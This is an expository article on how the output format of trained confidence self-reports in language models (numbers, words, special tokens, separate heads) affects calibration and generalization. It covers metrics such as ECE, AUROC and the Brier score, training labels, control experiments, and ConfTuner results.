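# How the output format of a trained self-report shapes its generalization

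## What a trained self-report is and how it is scored

A trained self-report is a language model's assessment of its own answer, which it has learned to give through training. After answering a trivia question, for instance, the model might add "Confidence: 60%". Prompting an ordinary model can produce a similar line, but the numbers tend to carry little information. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at high values for both right and wrong answers.

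Training can improve on this. It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond the questions and instructions used in training, and whether it matters if the report's format is a number, a word, a special token, or a reading from an extra output layer.

### From hidden states to words

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a stretch of text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this training task as remarkably consistent across most major models. To produce text, the model outputs a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the step (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

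Inside the network, each layer turns the text so far into hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one list for each token position. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) walks through what happens at the end. The final hidden state meets a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and the product is one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

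p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is a question about the capital of Australia, the logit for "Sydney" is 2, the logit for "Canberra" is 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Softmax gives "Sydney" a probability of about 0.73 and "Canberra" about 0.27.

That 0.73 sometimes works tolerably well as a measure of the model's confidence when the answer is one token long, but it is unreliable for longer answers because the model has to spread its probability over many phrasings of the same idea. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) stress this problem in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. A low probability may then reflect only an unusual wording, whether or not the answer is right. This is one reason to want a separate report about correctness.

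Fine-tuning is how a model learns to give one. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, define it as further training of a pretrained model on additional supervised data, so that it performs a specific task better. The most direct version updates every weight in the network, which is expensive. Many experiments on self-reports use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix θ₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

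y = θ₀x + BAx

B usually starts at zero (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. A square matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but a LoRA pair of rank 8 (A has eight rows, B eight columns) has only 65,536. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning for GPT-3.

### One answer in four report formats

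Suppose a model wrongly answers the question about Australia's capital with "Sydney" and assesses its answer as roughly 30% likely to be right. That assessment looks quite different in each format.

| Report format | What the model produces | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Sydney. Confidence: 30%" | The user, and any program that can extract the figure |
| Word | "Sydney. Confidence: low" | The user; a program can match the word but needs a rule for acting on it |
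| Special token | An "I don't know" token in place of "Sydney", or "Sydney" accompanied by a marker of doubt | A program; the user only if the interface displays or translates the token |
| Separate head | "Sydney" and, outside the text, the value 0.30 | Someone with access to the model's weights and hidden states |

A numeric report is text, so the model produces it through a softmax over tokens, as it does any other output. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuning method for numeric confidence, takes the logits for the tokens 0 to 100 (or 0 to 9) and computes a probability for each. The user sees only "30%" even if the model gave 30 a probability of 0.4 and 80 a probability of 0.35. Programs that read these reports also have to handle responses without a usable number. When Kapoor and colleagues prompted models for a probability and could not extract one, they recorded 0.5.

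Verbal categories are ordinary words or phrases from a fixed list. They are easy to read but coarse. For example, "low" could cover both 10% and 30%.

Special tokens come in two kinds. An abstain token means "I don't know" and can replace an answer. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add such a token to the vocabulary with a random initial embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model), so it starts with no meaning. For example, if the model would have continued "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany", they want it to produce the abstain token instead. An uncertainty marker leaves the answer in place. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, train a model to write the word "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever a step in its reasoning looks unreliable, and then continue to an answer. A program that monitors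 the output can react to the marker, for example by retrieving documents before the model answers.

A separate head writes nothing. It is an added output layer that maps a hidden state to a probability of being correct. In the version that Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) use in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, the calculation is

confidence = σ(v · h)

where h is the final hidden state, v is a vector learned in training, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Yax and colleagues train v together with LoRA adapters. If the language model stays frozen and only the head learns, the head is a probe. The difference in trainable weights is considerable: v has 4,096 of them for a hidden state of that width, against 65,536 for one LoRA pair in one matrix. An experiment that pits a probe against a LoRA-trained numeric report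 has changed a lot more than the format.

One common method straddles these categories. The experimenter asks the model whether its answer is correct, ignores the word it writes and reads the probabilities behind "yes" and "no":

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This approach uses the ordinary vocabulary and needs no extra layer, but the result never appears in the text. Reading it requires access to token probabilities, which users often lack, as Li and colleagues point out.

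### Calibration and discrimination

The quality of a report has two separate parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers reported at 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the tendency to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE, which Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) call the most common one in deep learning in their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. The experimenter sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n in its bin:

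ECE = sum over bins b of (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple reading, which Steyvers and colleagues give: the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counting as half,

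AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

A value of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance.

The Brier score takes in both qualities at once. With cⱼ for the confidence in answer j, and zⱼ equal to 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σⱼ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²

A lower score is also better here. If an answer has a true chance η of being right and the model reports c, the expected score is (c − η)² + η(1 − η). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when c = η, so reporting the true chance gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and developers use it to build losses and rewards for numeric reports.

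Now take ten answers, six of them correct, and a model that reports 60% every time. All ten land in one bin, where average confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is 0. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, every one a tie, so AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. The report is perfectly calibrated and of no use whatever for deciding which four answers to throw out. Other reports on the same ten answers score differently:

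| Reports on ten answers, six correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% on the six correct, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 80% on five answers (four correct), 40% on the other five (two correct) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The model in the middle row gives every correct answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, but it is far too confident in the wrong ones. A user who knew to set the cut-off at 90% could accept only the correct answers, but a user who took "85%" at face value would trust wrong answers too much. The model's ECE also depends on the width of the bins. The same reports give an ECE of 0.37 with bins ten percentage points wide and 0.31 with bins twice as wide, because the wider bins put all ten answers together.

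In real training runs, ECE can improve while AUROC gets worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics answers with confidence targets and then tested it on eight general-reasoning benchmarks. ECE improved from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC worsened from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had become less overconfident but somewhat worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which ECE alone would not have shown.

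Verbal confidence categories can be scored for discrimination, but scoring them for calibration requires assigning each one a probability. AUROC uses only the order of the categories, and "high" ranks above "medium" whatever their exact meanings. ECE and the Brier score require a numerical probability. If a model labels ten answers "medium" and six are correct, the ECE is 0 if "medium" means 60% and 0.1 if it means 50%. Li and colleagues therefore score high, medium and low by AUROC alone. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead spaces its categories, from "very low" to "very high", at equal intervals between 0 and 1. This makes a calibration score possible, but the score depends on the chosen spacing as well as the model's choice of words.

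An uncertainty marker is similarly either present or absent. If it accompanies three of the four wrong answers and one of the six correct ones, AUROC is 0.79, but ECE can't be computed until someone assigns the marker a probability. An abstain token is harder to score because it replaces the answer the experimenter would have graded. Cohen and colleagues measure precision (the share correct among the answers the model gives) and recall (the share correct among all questions). If the token replaces the four marked answers, precision is 5/6 and recall is 5/10.

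*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities and finds that, even for identical answers, which one looks better can depend on how they are compared.

### Transfer and interference

Transfer is improvement under conditions absent from training. "It generalizes" can mean several things, which need separate tests. For example, developers might train a model on trivia, with one fixed instruction, to end each answer with a percentage.

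- A new phrasing of the request asks for the same percentage in other words, such as "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?"
- A new report format asks for something other than a percentage. Li and colleagues do this when they train on 0% to 100% and test on high, medium and low.
- A new subject domain keeps the request and changes the questions. Steyvers and colleagues train on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia and test on medicine, law and common misconceptions.
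- A new self-assessment task changes the judgment itself. Steyvers and colleagues show the model two questions and have it pick the one it is more likely to answer correctly, with no confidence score for either.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, training a model to state its confidence on single questions brought some gains in new domains but did not reliably improve its ability to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

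Tests often change more than one condition at once. Li and colleagues also told their percentage-trained model to express its uncertainty while answering, and it responded with phrases like "I'm fairly certain". Both the prompt's wording and the report format had changed, so the result cannot be attributed to either one. The word "format" is also ambiguous. Kapoor and colleagues use it for the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so their test of transfer across formats changes what the model has to answer but not the form of its report.

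Improvement also needs a baseline, ideally the same model before training, under the same test conditions and in the same report format. Yax and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.04 before training and 0.73 after it. The first figure comes from written numbers and the second from a separate head, so the jump mixes the effect of training with a change of format, as they say themselves. (An untrained head outputs arbitrary values, which makes a like-for-like baseline impossible in their design.)

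Interference is a loss of skills the model had before it learned to report. It can range from a slight drop in accuracy to a complete loss of ability. The adapted networks of Yax and colleagues can no longer answer questions at all, because the training optimized only the confidence estimate. That is tolerable in their experiment, where the original model supplies the answers and the adapted copy supplies only the confidence, but it would be unacceptable in a product that needs both from a single set of weights.

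Interference can also distort the scores. If training changes which answers are correct, the ECE and AUROC from before and after training are computed on different sets of right and wrong answers, so part of an apparent gain in self-assessment may come from the change in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues checked for this in GPT-4.1-mini, one of their two models. Its accuracy changed by 0.01 (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.03), too little to explain the rise in discrimination.

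## Setting up training so that formats can be compared

Other differences in training can look like an effect of format. Suppose one team trains a model to write percentages, another trains a model to emit a marker of doubt, and the percentages turn out to be more accurate. The gap could be due to how each team set the target confidence for each training question, which questions it kept, whether it placed the report before or after the answer, or how it scored the report.

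*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares uncertainty expressed in words with uncertainty expressed in numbers, but the two formats involve very different training. The numbers come from a regression model trained to predict confidence directly, while the words come from a language model that writes them into its answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, two versions that use words score 0.78 and 0.73 for how faithfully the output reflects the model's own uncertainty, and the numeric version scores 0.81. This small gap could come from the format or from the training.

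### Where the labels come from

Nobody can look up the true probability that a model's answer is right, so developers need a substitute to train on. Take the question about Australia's capital again, and suppose the model answers it ten times, with "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. The common labels then disagree sharply:

| Label | Target for a "Sydney" answer | Target for a "Canberra" answer |
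|---|---|---|
| Graded correctness of this one answer | 0 | 1 |
| Group average: share of all ten answers that are correct | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Agreement: share of the ten that match this answer | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Even mix of correctness and group average | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The model answers this question correctly 30% of the time. The targets in the first, second and fourth rows also average 0.3 over the ten answers. The agreement targets average 0.58, so a model that learned them perfectly would be overconfident on this question.

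Graded correctness is the crudest label for a single answer because it is always 0 or 1, but it works with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Li and colleagues train ConfTuner this way. A group average is smoother, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same target, so it can teach the model which questions are hard but not which of its answers to a question are wrong. Wang and colleagues use the mix in the last row to get some of the benefits of both. They sample 50 answers per question and prove that the mixed target leaves the best confidence for each question unchanged under any proper scoring rule.

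("Group average" has another meaning in this literature, the average accuracy over a category of similar questions. Li and colleagues object that this treats every question in the category as equally hard.)

Agreement labels need no answer key, but they miss errors that a model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, sampled three extra answers to each of about a hundred trivia questions. All three extra answers agreed with the original error in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement labels would train the model to be certain of those errors.

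Training can make calibration worse. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) keeps the training method and the numeric report fixed and changes the target. When the target was agreement among ten samples, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.170 before training to 0.432. When the target was the model's normalized probability that its answer is true, ECE fell to 0.050. The raw agreement signal had an ECE of 0.093, so most of the error in the first case came from the training.

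Labels based on repeated sampling may still be useful. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across samples. On new kinds of questions, these probes detected false answers better than probes trained on graded correctness. The two results don't contradict each other, because this experiment used a different kind of report, different models and a measure of detection instead of calibration. Together they suggest that the best label may depend on what the report is for.

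Even the choice between graded correctness and a group average has no stable winner. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to write a numeric confidence after the answer, by reinforcement learning (the model samples responses and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward). Two of their versions started from the same checkpoint and differed in the label. These are their ECE scores:

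| Test set | 7B, graded correctness | 7B, group average | 30B, graded correctness | 30B, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics, as in training) | 0.092 | **0.079** | **0.029** | 0.039 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | **0.149** | 0.218 | 0.130 | **0.090** |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | **0.121** | **0.144** | 0.183 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.546 | **0.464** | **0.437** | 0.492 |

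The label that does better on every test set at 7B does worse at 30B. AUROC is more consistent, with the group average scoring higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Some of this may be noise between training runs, and on GPQA the two 30B versions also differ in accuracy (43% against 59%). Still, the gaps are large enough that a comparison of formats trained on different labels would be hard to interpret.

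A correct label doesn't guarantee that the model learns about correctness, either. Yax and colleagues trained on the exact probability that the original model gives to the right option of a multiple-choice question. One model's confidence then correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on arithmetic questions close to the training data. On medical topics absent from training, it correlated at 0.81 with accuracy but at 0.94 with how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a single option, right or wrong. Its confidence on those topics tracked something like agreement, although it wasn't trained on that.

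### A failed run and its rescue

The choice of which training questions to keep can matter even more than the label. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a clear example. Cacioli pre-registered the study, fixing the method and stopping criteria before collecting evaluation data.

The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Before training, it answered 57.2% of 1,000 held-out trivia questions correctly but gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its confidence predicted correctness barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. Its hidden states seemed to contain more information about correctness, since a probe on them reached an AUROC of 0.805.

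Cacioli then took 2,000 other trivia questions and sampled ten of the model's answers to each. The number of correct answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This target is a group average and needs an answer key, despite the word "self-consistency" in the paper's title. Each training example paired the model's most frequent answer with the target percentage, and Cacioli trained LoRA adapters to reproduce both.

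When the most frequent answer to a question was wrong, training on it might teach the model a falsehood. The registered plan therefore dropped these questions, which ruined the experiment even though the choice seems sensible.

The model got all ten samples right on 963 questions and all ten wrong on 729, with only 308 in between. The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 with a target of 5%. Of the 1,107 that remained, 87% had a target of 95%. A model can do well on such data by writing "95%" for every question, and Gemma largely did this, giving near-maximum confidence on 98.4% of questions. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and the registered rule required stopping.

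Cacioli then restored the 893 questions and trained again, changing nothing else. AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now reported 5% on 494 questions and 95% on 498, with almost nothing in between. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. So it had learned to separate its answers into two groups, but the percentages were well off. These figures imply an ECE of around 0.18.

Accuracy dropped to 49.7% in the rescued run. Filtering all the wrong answers out of the training data was meant to prevent this drop, but accuracy fell just as far in the filtered run, to 49.6%, which suggests that the wrong answers were not the cause.

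#### The shuffled-target control

Training might have improved the reports in the rescued run only by getting the model used to writing a percentage after an answer, or by showing it that low percentages exist. To check this, Cacioli trained another copy on the same questions, answers and percentages, but assigned the percentages to the questions at random. This copy could still learn the template and the overall mix of high and low values, but not the link between each question and its own target.

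The shuffled copy's AUROC was 0.501, which is chance level. Both copies reached a similar training loss, so the shuffled copy had memorized its arbitrary percentages about as well as the other copy had memorized the real ones. Only the copy trained on the real percentages generalized to new questions, which is good evidence that the gain came from pairing each question with its real target.

The control was less conclusive on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam not used in training. With real targets, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. The copy trained on shuffled targets stayed near the starting level on both, but its responses were so rambling that Cacioli could extract an answer from only 66 of 498, compared with 470 for the copy trained on real targets. A 23-point gain in accuracy from learning to state confidence would be remarkable, and a change in how the model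 formats its answers could explain part of it.

The control also can't show that the model uses its own knowledge, since the model might instead have learned that certain kinds of question tend to be hard. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested for this when predicting whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. They compared a probe on the hidden states of an early layer with a simple classifier that sees only the words of the question. The probe did no better than the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

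Cacioli's positive result is exploratory and comes from one model and one random seed. The failure is easier to explain and probably more general, because a model can't learn when to report low confidence from data with almost no low-confidence examples. If a developer had compared the filtered numeric run with an abstain token trained on plenty of unanswerable questions, the token would have performed much better because of its training data, not its format.

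Wang and colleagues keep the wrong answers instead of filtering them out, but compute the loss on those examples only over the confidence tokens. The model therefore learns to report low confidence in the answer without learning to produce it. They also draw equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of their raw targets were exactly 0 or 1.

### Before or after the answer

A report given before the answer can only be about the question, while one given afterwards can also take into account what the model wrote. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds a matching difference inside the network. A linear decoder could explain about 20% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated using the hidden state just before the answer, and about 75% using the hidden state just after it.

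Li and colleagues compared reporting confidence before and after the answer, using ConfTuner on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over five datasets, confidence given before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.643 and an ECE of 0.177, compared with 0.674 and 0.108 when it came after. On the mathematics questions of GSM8K, however, ECE was lower when confidence came first (0.095 against 0.128). The model had learned to report after answering, and they reversed the order only in the test prompt, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar instruction. In the untrained model, AUROC was practically the same in either order (0.595 before, 0.592 after).

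Finlay and colleagues compared confidence reports made before and after reasoning. They trained each version with the timing it was tested on and used the same group-average label for both. On mathematics, the 7B model reached an AUROC of 0.681 when it reported before reasoning and 0.793 when it reported after. The 30B model reached 0.508 and 0.787. Its early reports were close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, yet they had the better ECE (0.023 against 0.039) because the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

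The gap between early and late reports depends partly on what the model can know and partly on how hard the early report is to train, so one probably shouldn't conclude that the 30B model cannot foresee which problems it will solve. While developing their method, Finlay and colleagues found that early reports easily collapse to a handful of values when trained alongside other rewards. The group average is the same for every sampled response to a question, so if the early reports barely vary, neither do their rewards, which gives training little signal. They got around this by first training the early report alone. Without training, the gap tends to be small. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompted confidence before and after answering and finds the later report better in nearly all settings, but usually by a modest amount.

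The suitable label also depends on when the model gives its report. A group average suits an early report, because before answering the model can only estimate its chance of success on the question, while graded correctness suits a late report. Finlay and colleagues trained models to give both reports in one response, trained another version with the two labels swapped, and scored the late reports. The matched labels gave lower ECE at both model sizes on all three datasets outside mathematics. For the 30B model on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.111 with matched labels and 0.256 with swapped labels. On mathematics, the 7B model did marginally better with swapped labels, at 0.024 against 0.028.

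Papers can differ in the timing of the self-report as well as its format. The separate heads of Yax and colleagues predict success before the model answers, while ConfTuner's percentages normally come afterwards. If the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones better, timing is an obvious possible explanation.

### How far scores move with measurement alone

Rewording the request can shift confidence scores considerably without any training. Meyer and colleagues kept 99 answers from each of two models fixed and asked for confidence again in different words. One new prompt requested a probability of being correct from 0 to 100, and another requested the probability of being *wrong*, which they subtracted from one. The average report moved by 0.043 to 0.084. If a program accepted only answers with confidence of 0.8 or above, the new wording alone would have changed its decision on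 4% to 9% of them. Rewording raised AUROC for DeepSeek and lowered it for Claude, but these changes mean little because each model had only eight or nine wrong answers.

Grading was another source of error. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent mistakes by hand, they found seven correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and they threw out one disputed question. After these corrections, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. A confident, correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so training on that grade would teach the model to report lower confidence in an answer it got right.

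*Same Answer, Different Confidence* examines measurement on a larger scale, with five models and four datasets. Its main experiment keeps the answers, grades and stated confidence fixed and varies only how it measures the probability of the answer's tokens. It measures that probability with the answer placed either after the bare question or after the full prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence. Switching between the two changed the gap between stated confidence and token probability by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. The gaps themselves, measured after the bare question, averaged 0.304 and 0.145.

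The choice of prompt can determine which format scores better. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons. Token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question, which is clearly worse, and 0.757 after the full prompt, which is somewhat better. Grading answers by exact match also changed the ECE gap by 0.181 when the token probability followed the bare question. Different ways of estimating ECE changed it by at most 0.027.

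Switching the format of an untrained report is a bigger change than rewording the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models to give a number from 0 to 100, to choose one of five verbal labels, and to decide whether to answer or pass. If these formats measured the same thing, they should rank answers similarly. The rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions.

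The last of these is especially odd. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two points, and a pass earned nothing, so answering gives a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models still passed 26.8% of the time when they had claimed a confidence of 90 or more.

Numeric reports on different scales should be treated as different formats. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that when untrained models were asked for a value from 0 to 100, their three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative reports. For ConfTuner, Li and colleagues trained Llama on 0 to 100 but Qwen and Ministral on 0 to 9, so differences in results between Llama and the other two models could partly reflect the scale.

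### A design for a fair test

Wang and colleagues come fairly close to isolating the effect of format. They trained versions of one model on the same data with four kinds of target: low, medium or high; an integer from 0 to 9; probabilities in steps of 0.05; and probabilities in steps of 0.01. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.796 with the three words to 0.863 with steps of 0.01. But they tested each version only in the format it was trained on. Three words produce many more ties than a hundred numbers do, which can lower AUROC even if the model has learned just as much.

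A fairer test would hold four things constant.

- **Answers.** The original model answers every question once, someone checks the grades, and every trained version then assesses those same answers. That keeps changes in accuracy out of the scores. Supplying the answers seems fairly harmless: in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, giving a model its own answer back changed its average confidence by at most 0.022 in any setting. (Any loss of accuracy then needs a separate test in which each version answers for itself.)
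- **Labels.** Each answer gets one target, translated into every format by a fixed rule. The main comparison should use the same number of levels throughout, say 15%, 50% and 85% against low, medium and high. Otherwise the numeric version trains on finer information.
- **Trained weights.** Every version starts from the same checkpoint and trains LoRA adapters of the same size, in the same places, for the same number of steps. This applies to the separate head as well, with a probe on the frozen model as an extra comparison. The loss should also match as closely as possible. A squared error like ConfTuner's works for any fixed list of options once each option has a value.
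- **Timing.** Every report comes directly after the answer. An uncertainty marker can go there, but an abstain token that takes the answer's place can't, so that format needs its own experiment.

Each format also needs a shuffled-target control, several random seeds and several wordings of the request.

The trained versions then go through a grid, with training formats as rows and test formats as columns. Yax and colleagues did the same with subject matter, training on each of five datasets and testing on all five. Here is a small grid for two formats, with invented AUROC values:

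| | Tested with numbers | Tested with words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Trained on numbers | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Trained on words | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Reading down the columns shows that, in this made-up case, the two formats transfer about equally well and the advantage of numbers comes mostly from the test. When the test uses words, training on words raises the score by 0.15 and training on numbers raises it by 0.09, or 60% as much. When the test uses numbers, training on numbers raises the score by 0.14 and training on words raises it by 0.08, or 57% as much. Someone who tested each version only in its own format would see 0.72 for numbers against 0.70 for words and prefer numbers.

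Special tokens and separate heads are harder to fit into the grid. A new token has to be explained in the test prompt for any model that hasn't trained on it. A model trained on words has no separate head, so the experimenter must fit a probe to its frozen hidden states, which requires its own labeled data. The fair baseline for the separate-head column is a probe fitted the same way to the original model.

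Comparing formats takes little compute, at least for supervised fine-tuning of small models. ConfTuner needed 2,000 examples and four minutes of training on four GPUs. At that rate, training four formats on both real and shuffled targets, with three seeds each, would take 24 runs and under two hours.

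## Training a model to report confidence in numbers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, were the first to fine-tune a language model to state probabilities for its own answers. Their training set held about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's answer and a percentage giving GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem.

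They then tested GPT-3 on two kinds of problem absent from training. One set allowed several right answers ("Name any prime number below 208") and was much easier for the model, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21% in training. The other set, multiplication and division, was harder. The model's stated percentages generalized better to the easier set, where their Brier score was 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a constant guess tuned on the training data and 0.374 for the probability the model assigned to its answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, the percentages scored 0.155, about the same as the constant guess (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104).

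Later work uses the same basic method but changes most of its parts. Developers now usually set a target for each question or answer instead of a whole category, and they use losses that depend on how far off a number is. Many also use reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but they used supervised fine-tuning because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

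### What cross-entropy misses

The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token:

cross-entropy = −ln q(target)

Suppose the target is 81 and the model gives "81" a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.6 whether the other 0.99 is on "80" or on "20". The pretrained model may already represent 80 and 81 as similar, but the loss treats every number other than 81 as equally wrong.

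Lin and colleagues observed that GPT-3 seemed to write a percentage such as 96% only if that exact number had appeared in training. When they trained it to report confidence using five words instead of numbers, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than an ordered list from "lowest" to "highest". The model was apparently learning a set of labels and got little help from their order.

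Cross-entropy also works badly with the simplest label, graded correctness. Suppose a model answers 70% of a large group of questions correctly but can't tell the questions apart. The targets are 100 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches those frequencies, with probability 0.7 on "100" and 0.3 on "0". If the model then writes its most likely token, it reports 100% every time. Developers who use cross-entropy therefore need a smoother label, such as a group average. Even that may not be enough if most averages are extreme, as in Cacioli's rescued run, where the model learned to write little except 5% and 95%.

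### The tokenized Brier score

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the number tokens and replaces the loss. The model answers a question, and a grader sets y to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A softmax over the allowed numbers 0 to N gives each number i a probability qᵢ. The loss is

tokenized Brier score = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Each squared term is the error the model would make by writing i, and qᵢ is the chance that it writes i. Take a wrong answer (y = 0) and a model with a probability of 0.7 on "90" and 0.3 on "50":

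0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.567 + 0.075 = 0.642

If the 0.7 probability moves from "90" to "80", the loss falls to 0.523 because the error is smaller. Cross-entropy with a target of 0 wouldn't fall.

To find the optimum, suppose the answer has a true chance η of being right. As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected error from writing i is (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η), which is smallest for the number nearest to η. The expected loss is an average of these errors, weighted by the probabilities qᵢ. An average is lowest when all its weight is on the smallest item, so the best the model can do is to put a probability of 1 on the nearest number. With η = 0.667 and a scale of 0 to 100, that number is 67. (If η lies exactly halfway between two numbers, any split between them is equally good.)

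Spreading probability around the right value therefore doesn't minimize the loss. In the example above, the average report is 78%, and its squared error is 0.608. The remaining 0.034 of the loss is the variance of the report, which is the penalty for spreading probability over two numbers.

The proof describes the best possible report for each question, but a model trained on a couple of thousand examples may not reach it. The softmax also covers only the allowed numbers, so the loss does not train the model to write a number rather than other text. The trained Llama sometimes left out its confidence or repeated text, so Li and colleagues added the ordinary language-modeling loss for Llama. This improved its ECE from 0.072 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

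### ConfTuner on unseen datasets

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them there and on four other datasets. These are the scores before and after training:

| Test set | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (as in training), ECE | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), ECE | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
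| TriviaQA, ECE | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning), ECE | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ECE | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |
| Average of the four unseen sets, ECE | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.380 → 0.210 |
| Average of the four unseen sets, AUROC | 0.568 → 0.658 | 0.598 → 0.678 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

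ECE fell and AUROC rose in every combination of model and dataset, although some changes were negligible. For instance, Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA went from 0.513 to 0.515.

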